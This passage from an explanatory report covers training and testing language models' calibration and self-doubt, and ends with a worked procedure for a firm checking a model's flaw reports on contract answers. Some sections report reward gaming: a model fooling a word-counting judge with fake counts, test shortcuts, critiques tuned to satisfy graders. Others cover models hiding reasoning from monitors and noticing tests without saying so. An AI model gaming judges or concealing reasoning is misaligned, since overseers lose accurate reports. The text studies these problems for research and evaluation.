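A model that says "100%" every time would produce results like those in the second row. With 63% of its answers right, its ECE would be 0.37 and its AUROC exactly 0.50. RLCR made the confidence figures useful with hardly any loss of accuracy. On the other tasks, the figures were off by 21 percentage points on average, but they ranked the answers about as well as on HotpotQA. A user with some answers already marked right or wrong could correct the scale, as described in the first section. An AUROC of 0.68 is still modest, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

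In the same experiment, training with the reward improved calibration far more than prompting did. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model in the second row to analyse its uncertainty before giving a figure, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's ECE was still 0.09 when they told it to skip that analysis. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses a Brier-based reward, and applies it to confidence that the model states during its reasoning as well as with its answer.

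The proof that the Brier term doesn't reduce accuracy concerns which answers earn the highest reward, and training may not produce those answers. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (April 2026) varied the weight of the Brier term and found that better calibration tended to come with lower accuracy. Their alternative rewards the model for a difference in confidence between good and bad stretches of its reasoning.

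They stop the reasoning at several points, make the model answer from there several times, and count how many of the answers are right. A small additional network, called a probe, estimates the chance of success from the model's internal state at each point. The reward then includes

confidence margin = average estimate where at least half the answers are right − average estimate elsewhere

If the estimates average 0.8 at the promising points and 0.5 at the others, the margin is 0.3. The model gets a small fraction of this margin in addition to the reward for a correct final answer.

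Across five sets of maths problems, this method reached 61.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.091, compared with 62.1% and 0.130 for ordinary reinforcement learning. RLCR did worse, with 61.0% and 0.189, although it was better calibrated on one of the easier sets. The comparison with RLCR isn't quite fair, because RLCR's confidence came from the model's words and the new method's came from the probe, so Wang and colleagues also tested a Brier penalty on the probe's estimates. On a set of hard competition problems, applying this penalty throughout the reasoning instead of only to the final estimate lowered ECE from 0.317 to 0.171, which was most of the gain. With the margin, ECE was 0.123.

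A chat user can't see the probe's estimates, so this method does little for someone who asks a model how sure it is. It is more useful to developers, who could use the probe to decide when a model should stop or ask for help. Training can also change a model's manner of doubt as a side effect. On the same competition problems, ordinary reinforcement learning greatly reduced the number of self-correcting phrases in the model's reasoning, while the margin method left them about as common as before. Neither reward depended on these phrases.

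### Training on the model's own consistency

In June 2026, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues trained a model for faithful calibration in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, a goal some of them had earlier pursued with prompts in *MetaFaith*. The model attaches a confidence figure to each sentence. Its main reward depends on how closely these figures match its intrinsic confidence, estimated from repeated answers. Further reward terms cover correctness and ordinary calibration.

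The metacognitive part asks the model to predict how well its figures match, and scores the prediction:

self-assessment = 1 − (predicted match − actual match)²

If three of four sentences have suitable figures, the actual match is 0.75. A model that predicted 0.75 scores 1, and one that predicted 0.25 scores 0.75. Among the answers whose figures match better than average, training gives more weight to those with a higher self-assessment score. The table shows average faithfulness over ten datasets, where 1 is perfect. (The measure is a revised one, so the numbers aren't comparable with those in the section on hedges.)

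| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| With a *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Reinforcement learning without the self-assessment | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning with it | 0.84 | 0.83 |

With *MetaFaith* prompts, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, so the small trained models were more faithful than much larger ones that had only received instructions. Liu and colleagues had a separate model rewrite each answer with hedging phrases that matched the stated confidence figures, and faithfulness hardly changed. Those figures followed intrinsic confidence at both high and low levels, so the gain didn't come from hedging everything equally.

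Even a perfectly faithful model would not flag the "honest mistakes" described in the first section, and the trained Llama model answered only 41% of questions correctly. Compared with reinforcement learning without self-assessment, adding it improved the Brier score for the link between intrinsic confidence and accuracy from 0.26 to 0.19 for Qwen but worsened it from 0.20 to 0.26 for Llama. Liu and colleagues trained only open models with up to eight billion parameters, so it is unclear how much a leading model would gain.

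### Confessions and honest mistakes

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method in which a model completes a task and then writes a "confession" about how well it followed its instructions. In the confession, the model lists what a good answer should have done, judges whether its own answer did it, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. Another model scores the confession for honesty alone, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer.

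The January 2026 post explains why training should usually reward honesty. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of passing the tests with a shortcut. Training on the test results then favours the shortcut. In the report, however, the model can point to the shortcut, and the judge can easily confirm it. If an honest account convinces the judge more often than a cover story would, honesty earns the higher reward.

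Barak and colleagues tested this with writing tasks that set an exact number of words for each sentence. They deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it, for example by putting "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting answers that broke the rule. But the model's reports, scored by the same judge, became more accurate and eventually disclosed nearly all of these failures.

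A newer training run gave similar results on other kinds of misbehaviour. When the model had misbehaved, its reports became more likely to list the misbehaviour as a failure and less likely to express only uncertainty. When it hadn't, the reports were mostly right even before training. This is encouraging, because a useful report must also avoid flagging good answers. The reports may have become more thorough as well as more honest, and the post doesn't separate the two effects.

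The method is much less suited to catching honest mistakes. Barak and colleagues found that reports were more likely to miss a failure when the model had been confused than when it had misbehaved intentionally. A model that writes "(12)" after a sentence it hasn't counted can report that it didn't count, but a model that has learned the wrong date for a treaty has no information about the error to report. Its report may list "give the correct date" as a requirement and honestly but wrongly mark it as met.

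Training may not correct this, because the judge works without an answer key. Barak and colleagues count that as an advantage, since it allows OpenAI to train confessions on every kind of task. But a judge without the correct date may also accept the report and reward it. RLCR, by contrast, penalises confidence in a wrong answer whether or not the model detected the error. The report's format is another limit, because a model may answer the questions honestly and still omit a problem they don't cover.

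A confession is therefore better evidence about a model's conduct than about facts. If a model admits that it skipped an instruction, took a shortcut or knowingly guessed, the admission is worth acting on. A report that admits nothing gives much less assurance, because a model with a false belief would not know it had an error to report.

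## A procedure for testing self-doubt before relying on it

Published results vary too much between models, tasks and wordings to establish how far to trust a particular model's doubts about a particular kind of work. Anyone who wants to rely on those doubts has to measure them, and the main expense is having a competent person mark a couple of hundred answers right or wrong. In a hypothetical example, a firm's staff ask a model about supplier contracts, such as how much notice the firm must give to leave one or whether damages are capped. A manager proposes asking the model whether each answer has a serious flaw.

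### Naming the decision

The first step is to write down which decision the doubt will inform, because that determines what counts as an error and how much a false alarm matters. In the firm, the decision is which answers a contracts specialist reviews before anyone acts on them. Giving the notice period as 60 days when the contract requires 90 therefore counts as an error, but clumsy wording doesn't.

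Without a named decision, a test can easily end up measuring how reassured the staff feel. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of people taking advice from AI, and uses a definition of appropriate reliance as people's ability to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice and to act upon that discrimination". A trust rating doesn't capture this ability, since someone who accepts every answer may trust the system highly. Giving people more information may not help them either. The interventions in these studies improved appropriate reliance in seven cases, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

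The decision people are asked to make can also change what they look at. While preparing an experiment on AI fact-checking for *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) first asked people whether a claim was true. People often read the source documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation, so the researchers instead asked them whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The firm faces this second kind of choice, so its test should ask people to make it.

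### Collecting and marking the answers

The test answers should come from the same kind of work, and take the same form, as the answers people will rely on. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models and found that forced-choice questions overstated their competence compared with open questions about the same material. A multiple-choice quiz on contract law would therefore be a poor substitute for the free-text answers that the firm's staff read.

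The test also needs enough errors. When Hayes and colleagues built their error detector, they favoured question sets on which strong models get 20% to 80% right, because easier sets contain too few wrong answers and harder sets too few right ones. Suppose only about 10% of the firm's everyday answers are wrong, but it picks its harder questions for the test and collects 200 answers, 80 of them wrong.

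A specialist grades the answers against the contracts before anyone has seen the model's doubts. The firm should decide beforehand how to count awkward cases, especially refusals. Hayes and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, while Sadi and colleagues put them in a separate category. A separate category is safer when the test concerns doubt, because refusals usually sound doubtful.

It also helps to include questions that the model answered correctly on one occasion and wrongly on another. A model might raise more doubts about hard questions whatever answer it gave, and those doubts would still be informative. Hayes and colleagues checked for this using 397 questions that the models they tested had answered both correctly and wrongly. Their detector still ranked the right answers higher, so it was responding to more than difficulty. If the firm's flags failed that check, staff might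 do just as well to send every difficult-looking question to the specialist.

### The request and its control

Next, the firm sends the same request about every answer, right or wrong: "Does this answer have a serious flaw? If so, name the flaw and the clause that shows it. If not, reply 'none found'." Each request goes into a new conversation that presents the answer as the user's, to avoid the ownership bias. A script should send the requests, because a person who suspects an answer may phrase the question more pointedly. Sending the request twice for 30 or so of the answers shows roughly how often the verdict changes when the request doesn't.

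The control request asks for support instead of flaws: "Does this answer have strong support in the contract? If so, name the support and the clause that shows it. If not, reply 'none found'." The tester sends it with the same 200 answers, in separate conversations, to measure how much the model's replies depend on the answer and how much on the question. If the model reports serious flaws or strong support in the same answers depending on which it was asked for, neither reply is strong evidence on its own.

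Asking the model how reliable its doubts are cannot replace testing them. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* compared models' explanations of their errors with their accuracy and confidence in other sessions, and found that the explanations did not always match.

### Grading the named faults blind

A fault can sound serious without being real, so a grader who doesn't know which answers are right should check each one. To remove the model's tone, an assistant who hasn't seen the marks first rewrites each fault as a plain question about the contract. "I'm quite concerned that this answer may have overlooked a significant change to clause 14.2" becomes "Does Amendment 3 replace clause 14.2?" The grader receives the rewritten question and the contract, but not the original question or the answer, because anyone who read those alongside the contract would soon work out whether the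 answer is right. The assistant also rewrites the reasons from the control request, which are mixed in with the faults.

The firm counts a fault as confirmed if it is real and concerns a passage that the answer relies on, even if it would not change the answer. A right answer can therefore have a confirmed fault. For example, Amendment 3 may replace clause 14.2 but repeat the same notice period, so an answer that relies on clause 14.2 still gives the right period. If the firm counted only faults that would change the answer, every answer with a confirmed fault would be wrong by definition. The false-alarm rate would then be zero, and the test would only mark the answers a second time.

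If there are too many faults for people to grade, a model can do some of the grading, provided that it stays fixed and someone checks its verdicts. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) used one model to judge whether other models had explicitly identified an error, keeping its version and prompt constant and turning off random variation. The judge's verdicts matched a set of hand labels perfectly and agreed closely with those of an independent second judge (a kappa of 0.84).

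### Counting the flags

Suppose the model reports a serious flaw in 52 of the 80 wrong answers and 72 of the 120 right ones. Some of these reports are too vague to check against the contract, and most of the rest describe flaws that turn out not to exist.

| What counts as a flag | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Likelihood ratio (95% interval) | Flagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
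| "Serious flaw" | 52 of 80 (65%) | 72 of 120 (60%) | 1.08 (0.87 to 1.35) | 42% |
| Fault specific enough to check | 44 of 80 (55%) | 58 of 120 (48%) | 1.14 (0.87 to 1.49) | 43% |
| Fault confirmed in the contract | 36 of 80 (45%) | 6 of 120 (5%) | 9.0 (4.0 to 20) | 86% |

The model's own verdict is nearly worthless here. Before anyone asked for flaws, 40% of the answers were wrong, and among those with a "serious flaw" the share is 42%. The hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by 5 percentage points, and even that could be chance:

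95% interval = difference ± 1.96 × √(hit rate × (1 − hit rate) ÷ wrong answers + false-alarm rate × (1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ right answers)

This comes to 5 ± 14 points, or about −9 to +19. Reliably detecting a true difference of 5 points would take roughly 1,500 wrong and 1,500 right answers, and a signal that weak would hardly be worth the effort.

Asking for specific faults barely improves matters, because the model names a checkable clause for nearly half of the right answers as well. Almost all the improvement comes from opening the contract. The ratio rises to 9, though with only six flagged right answers it is a rough estimate. Its interval comes from

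interval = ratio × e^(±1.96 × s), where s = √((1 − hit rate) ÷ flagged wrong answers + (1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ flagged right answers)

Here s is 0.42, which gives a range of 4 to 20. Even this range is too narrow if several answers concern the same contract, because one confusing contract can cause several related errors. The usual remedy is the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data. The firm would resample whole contracts, much as Sadi and colleagues resampled whole questions for one of their main comparisons.

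The control request changes how this success should be interpreted. Suppose the model claims strong support for 70 of the wrong answers and 108 of the right ones when asked for support. Since it also reported serious flaws in 52 of the wrong answers and 72 of the right ones, at least 42 wrong answers and 60 right ones received both verdicts. For more than half of the answers, the model reported whichever the firm asked for, a serious flaw or strong support.

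Suppose the graders also check the claimed support and find that it doesn't hold for 30 of the wrong answers and 6 of the right ones. That gives a ratio of 7.5, close to the 9 from checking the doubts. Checking the model's reasons against the contract works well even when those reasons favour the answer, so the firm should keep the check and attribute only a little of the benefit to the self-doubt.

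### Turning a ratio into a rule

The firm can now decide how to handle flagged answers, ideally using a formula it chose before seeing the results. Suppose a full review by the specialist takes 20 minutes, and a missed error wastes two hours on average. Reviewing an answer then saves time on average if its chance of being wrong is above 20 ÷ 120, or about 17%.

By that standard, the specialist should have reviewed all 200 test answers, because even those with no confirmed fault were wrong 28% of the time. But the test questions were hard. Everyday answers are wrong 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying those odds by the ratio of 9 makes them even. An everyday answer flagged with a confirmed fault therefore has a 50% chance of being wrong, compared with 6% for one without, so only the flagged answers are worth reviewing. At the low end of the interval, with a ratio of 4,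 a flagged answer would still have a 31% chance of being wrong, well above the threshold. The model's bare verdict of "serious flaw" would raise the chance only from 10% to about 11%, which would not change which answers the specialist reviews.

The savings are smaller than a ratio of 9 might suggest. Of 1,000 everyday answers, 100 are wrong. The model would name about 490 checkable faults, and looking them up at three minutes each would take about 25 hours. The specialist would then spend 30 hours reviewing 90 answers and catch 45 of the errors. The 55 missed errors would take up another 110 hours. The total is 165 hours, compared with 200 if nothing is checked and 333 if the specialist reviews every answer.

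All of this assumes that the model doubts everyday answers at the same rates as the hard ones in the test, which may not be true. The firm can find out by having the specialist review a random sample of unflagged answers each month. It should also check what staff do with the flags, by recording whether they would use an answer before and after seeing its flag. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this design with AI advice, having people make a decision, see the advice and then decide again.

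The firm has to repeat the test after any change to the model or the prompts, with new answers from the new model, because a new model makes different errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found that two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. Its proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder for them to correct. If that is right, an upgrade could improve the answers and make the remaining errors harder to catch by asking for doubt. (Those models are old, and the comparison covers only three of them.)

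### Other ways to find the errors

The firm can test any method of finding wrong answers on the same 200 answers, and it should compare self-doubt with at least one other method before choosing it.

The simplest method is to ask each question several times and see whether the answers agree. Hayes and colleagues estimate that one common version takes five to ten times as much compute as a single answer. On the short factual questions discussed in an earlier section, agreement did better than the adjusted confidence figures. But when Hayes and colleagues sampled repeatedly from Llama 3.1 8B on a hard set of questions, the results stayed near chance, and drawing more samples didn't help. The same method worked on easy questions with short answers. Agreement is also hard to interpret in longer answers. *Toward Epistemic Stability* warns that two long responses can be very similar because both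 omit the same thing.

Asking a second model to judge an answer requires about one extra answer, but its opinion may not help much. On 1,953 answers, an AI judge in the study by Hayes and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.53, barely above chance and below the 0.61 of the models' own stated confidence. A detector they trained reached 0.86 on the same answers. The choice of training examples also mattered. A version trained only on answers from four strong models had an average AUROC of 0.65 on models it hadn't seen, and adding answers from weaker models raised that to 0.81.

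An organisation could use a detector like this one without training its own. The detector's probabilities need adjusting for each new model, but about 100 marked answers are enough. On four new models, the adjustment reduced expected calibration error from 0.21–0.30 to 0.05–0.08. The firm could use half of its 200 answers for the adjustment and the other half for the test. It shouldn't expect an AUROC of 0.86, because that figure fell to 0.81 when the detector didn't receive labels identifying the model and the question set, and the detector wasn't trained on supplier contracts.

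Checking an answer with tools or sources can take anywhere from a few seconds, for running a program, to hours, for reading, but it can supply information that the model lacks. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested two correction methods with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored wrong and right first answers separately. In CoVe, the model checks its answer by asking itself questions about it. In RARR, the model looks for outside evidence and revises its answer to fit. CoVe corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and made 7.5% of right ones wrong, while RARR corrected 47.1% and made 4.5% wrong. If we treat a change of answer as a flag, its likelihood ratio is at least 5 for CoVe and 10 for RARR. Outside evidence helped most on algebra problems, where RARR corrected 49.3% of errors and CoVe corrected 36.0%. On graduate-level science questions, the two methods corrected almost the same share.

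People seem to value the sources too. In the main experiment by Warren and colleagues, 208 people each judged eight AI fact-checks and could open the documents behind them. They rated these documents the most useful information, regardless of whether the AI was right, whether it was certain, or whether they saw an explanation. One group read explanations of why the AI was uncertain, which is close to requested self-doubt. Both kinds of explanation in the experiment led people to use the documents less often, though people still turned to them when an explanation seemed flawed. The usefulness ratings don't prove that the documents led to better decisions. Warren and colleagues note that in an earlier study, where sources appeared as links, people clicked on one only 22% to 28% of the time. The firm would do well to print the clause beside the flag.

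### Reading the model's working, or its internal activity

The reasoning that some products show before a model's answer may include doubts that the answer leaves out, but recent models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. On December 2, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported tests of the hardest maths problems that models can solve without written working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a post from Anthropic's interpretability team, describes a similar jump for Claude Mythos 5.2.

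A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without visible working could presumably also notice a difficulty without writing about it, so the absence of doubt in its visible reasoning is weak reassurance. AISI is concerned with whether people can catch AI agents that misbehave. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. They did not test whether visible reasoning has become a worse guide to ordinary mistakes, so the firm would have to measure that itself.

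Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model together. One copy describes a snapshot of the model's internal activity in words, and the other tries to rebuild the snapshot from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the internal activity. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers using the method found cases in which the model seemed to believe that it was being tested but didn't say so.

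This training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. A description that reads "the model is unsure of the date" could be wrong, and the researchers confirmed their findings by other means. Lindsey writes that tools of this kind are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says of monitoring in general that many techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

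These readings also require access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial chat service don't have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions for popular open models, so a firm that runs its own model could try one. The simpler readings in earlier sections had mixed success at finding errors, and even a perfectly accurate reading would miss errors that the model makes with high internal confidence.

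### How a good result can mislead

Natural errors take time to collect, so testers often plant errors instead. *The Self-Correction Illusion* inserted a false claim into an agent's reasoning and kept only the tasks in which the agent carried on without correcting it. Each experiment compared several conditions on the same 30 tasks. This is a sensible way to study whether the apparent source of a claim affects how often a model objects to it, but it gives no false-alarm rate because every task contained an error. Experiments by Tsui and by Phan and colleagues also suggest that planted errors can be much easier to catch than natural ones. The firm can use planted errors to check that its script and graders work, but should leave them out of the reported rates.

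Fluent writing can sway the graders even with the tone removed. A fault that cites two clauses and a definition looks like careful work, and a tired grader may confirm it after a glance at the contract. The firm can guard against this by writing 20 plausible but false faults and mixing them in with the real ones. If the graders confirm more than one or two of the false ones, the firm needs better instructions or different graders.

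Errors that both models make are harder to notice. Suppose the firm saves money by having a second model mark the answers, and both models overlook an amendment that exists only as a scanned image. The second model then marks a wrong answer as right. If the first model raised no doubt, the error never appears in the results, and if it did, its justified doubt counts as a false alarm. A person should therefore mark the answers from the original documents, or at least a random sample of those on which the two models agree.

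A test also loses its value if people keep adjusting the prompt until the result looks good. Suppose the firm tries 20 useless wordings, each on a fresh set of answers. At the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to work. Trying them all on the same 200 answers carries a similar risk. The firm can avoid this by choosing the wording on one set of answers and testing it once on another, keeping all the answers to a given question in the same set.

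Developers face a stronger version of this problem. If they reward a model for naming faults that a grader confirms, it may learn to name faults that are real but trivial, such as a misnumbered schedule. Its critiques would then increasingly resemble the ones that had been informative, while a growing share of its right answers would have a confirmed fault. OpenAI's word-counting experiment in the previous section shows how readily a model can learn what satisfies a judge. It helps to ask new questions, such as ones about contracts signed since the last test, and to count false alarms every time.

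### Long answers and open questions

A ten-page contract memo is rarely all right or all wrong, so the firm can split it into separate claims, mark each one right or wrong, and match each doubt to the claim it concerns. A doubt counts as a hit only if that claim is wrong. Without this rule, a memo with one error and a dozen scattered caveats would look like a success. Fifty memos with 12 claims each give 600 claims, but claims in the same memo tend to be right or wrong together, so the confidence intervals should come from resampling whole memos.

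Claim-by-claim marking misses omissions, because every sentence in a memo can be true even if the memo never mentions that the contract renews automatically. Before reading the memo, the specialist can list the points that any adequate answer must cover, and then mark each missing point as an error. The specialist can then check whether a doubt such as "I may have overlooked a renewal clause" matches an actual error.

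Some questions have no answer yet, such as whether a court would enforce an unusual penalty clause. The firm should leave these out of the rates and report how many there were. Marking them by majority opinion would reward the model for agreeing with the majority. The firm can still score parts of such an answer, including whether the cited cases exist and whether their holdings are stated correctly. If a court later settles the question, the firm can score the rest, provided it saved the answer and the model's stated doubt at the time. Testing on disputes that courts have already settled is quicker, but the model's training data may include the outcomes, which would make its answers and confidence look better than they would on a live dispute.

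### Reporting the result

A report on such a test should let a stranger recalculate the rates and judge whether they would apply elsewhere. It should also list every departure from the original plan. Sadi and colleagues list nine, including a repeat-question check that they never ran and the fact that most answers had one rater instead of two. They also published the original label wherever they changed one, so readers can judge the corrections for themselves. For the firm, a short report might look like this:

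| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which contract answers a specialist reviews before use |
| Model and date | Exact version, reasoning setting, dates of the test |
| Answers | 200 free-text answers to harder questions; 80 wrong; marked from the contracts by one specialist; refusals counted separately |
| Requests | Full wording of the flaw request and the control; new conversation each time |
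| Grading | Two graders who saw neither the questions nor the answers; confirmed 1 of 20 false faults |
| Flag | Named fault confirmed in the contract |
| Hit rate | 36 of 80, 45% (95% interval 35% to 56%) |
| False-alarm rate | 6 of 120, 5% (2% to 11%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 9 (4 to 20) |
| Control | Claimed support failed the check for 30 of 80 wrong and 6 of 120 right answers; ratio 7.5 |
| Everyday use | 10% of answers wrong; 50% with a confirmed fault, 6% without |
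| Rule | Review every answer with a confirmed fault, plus a monthly random sample of the rest |
| Not scored | Number of answers on open questions, and why |
| Departures from the plan | Every change, with its reason |
| Next test | After any change to the model or the prompts |
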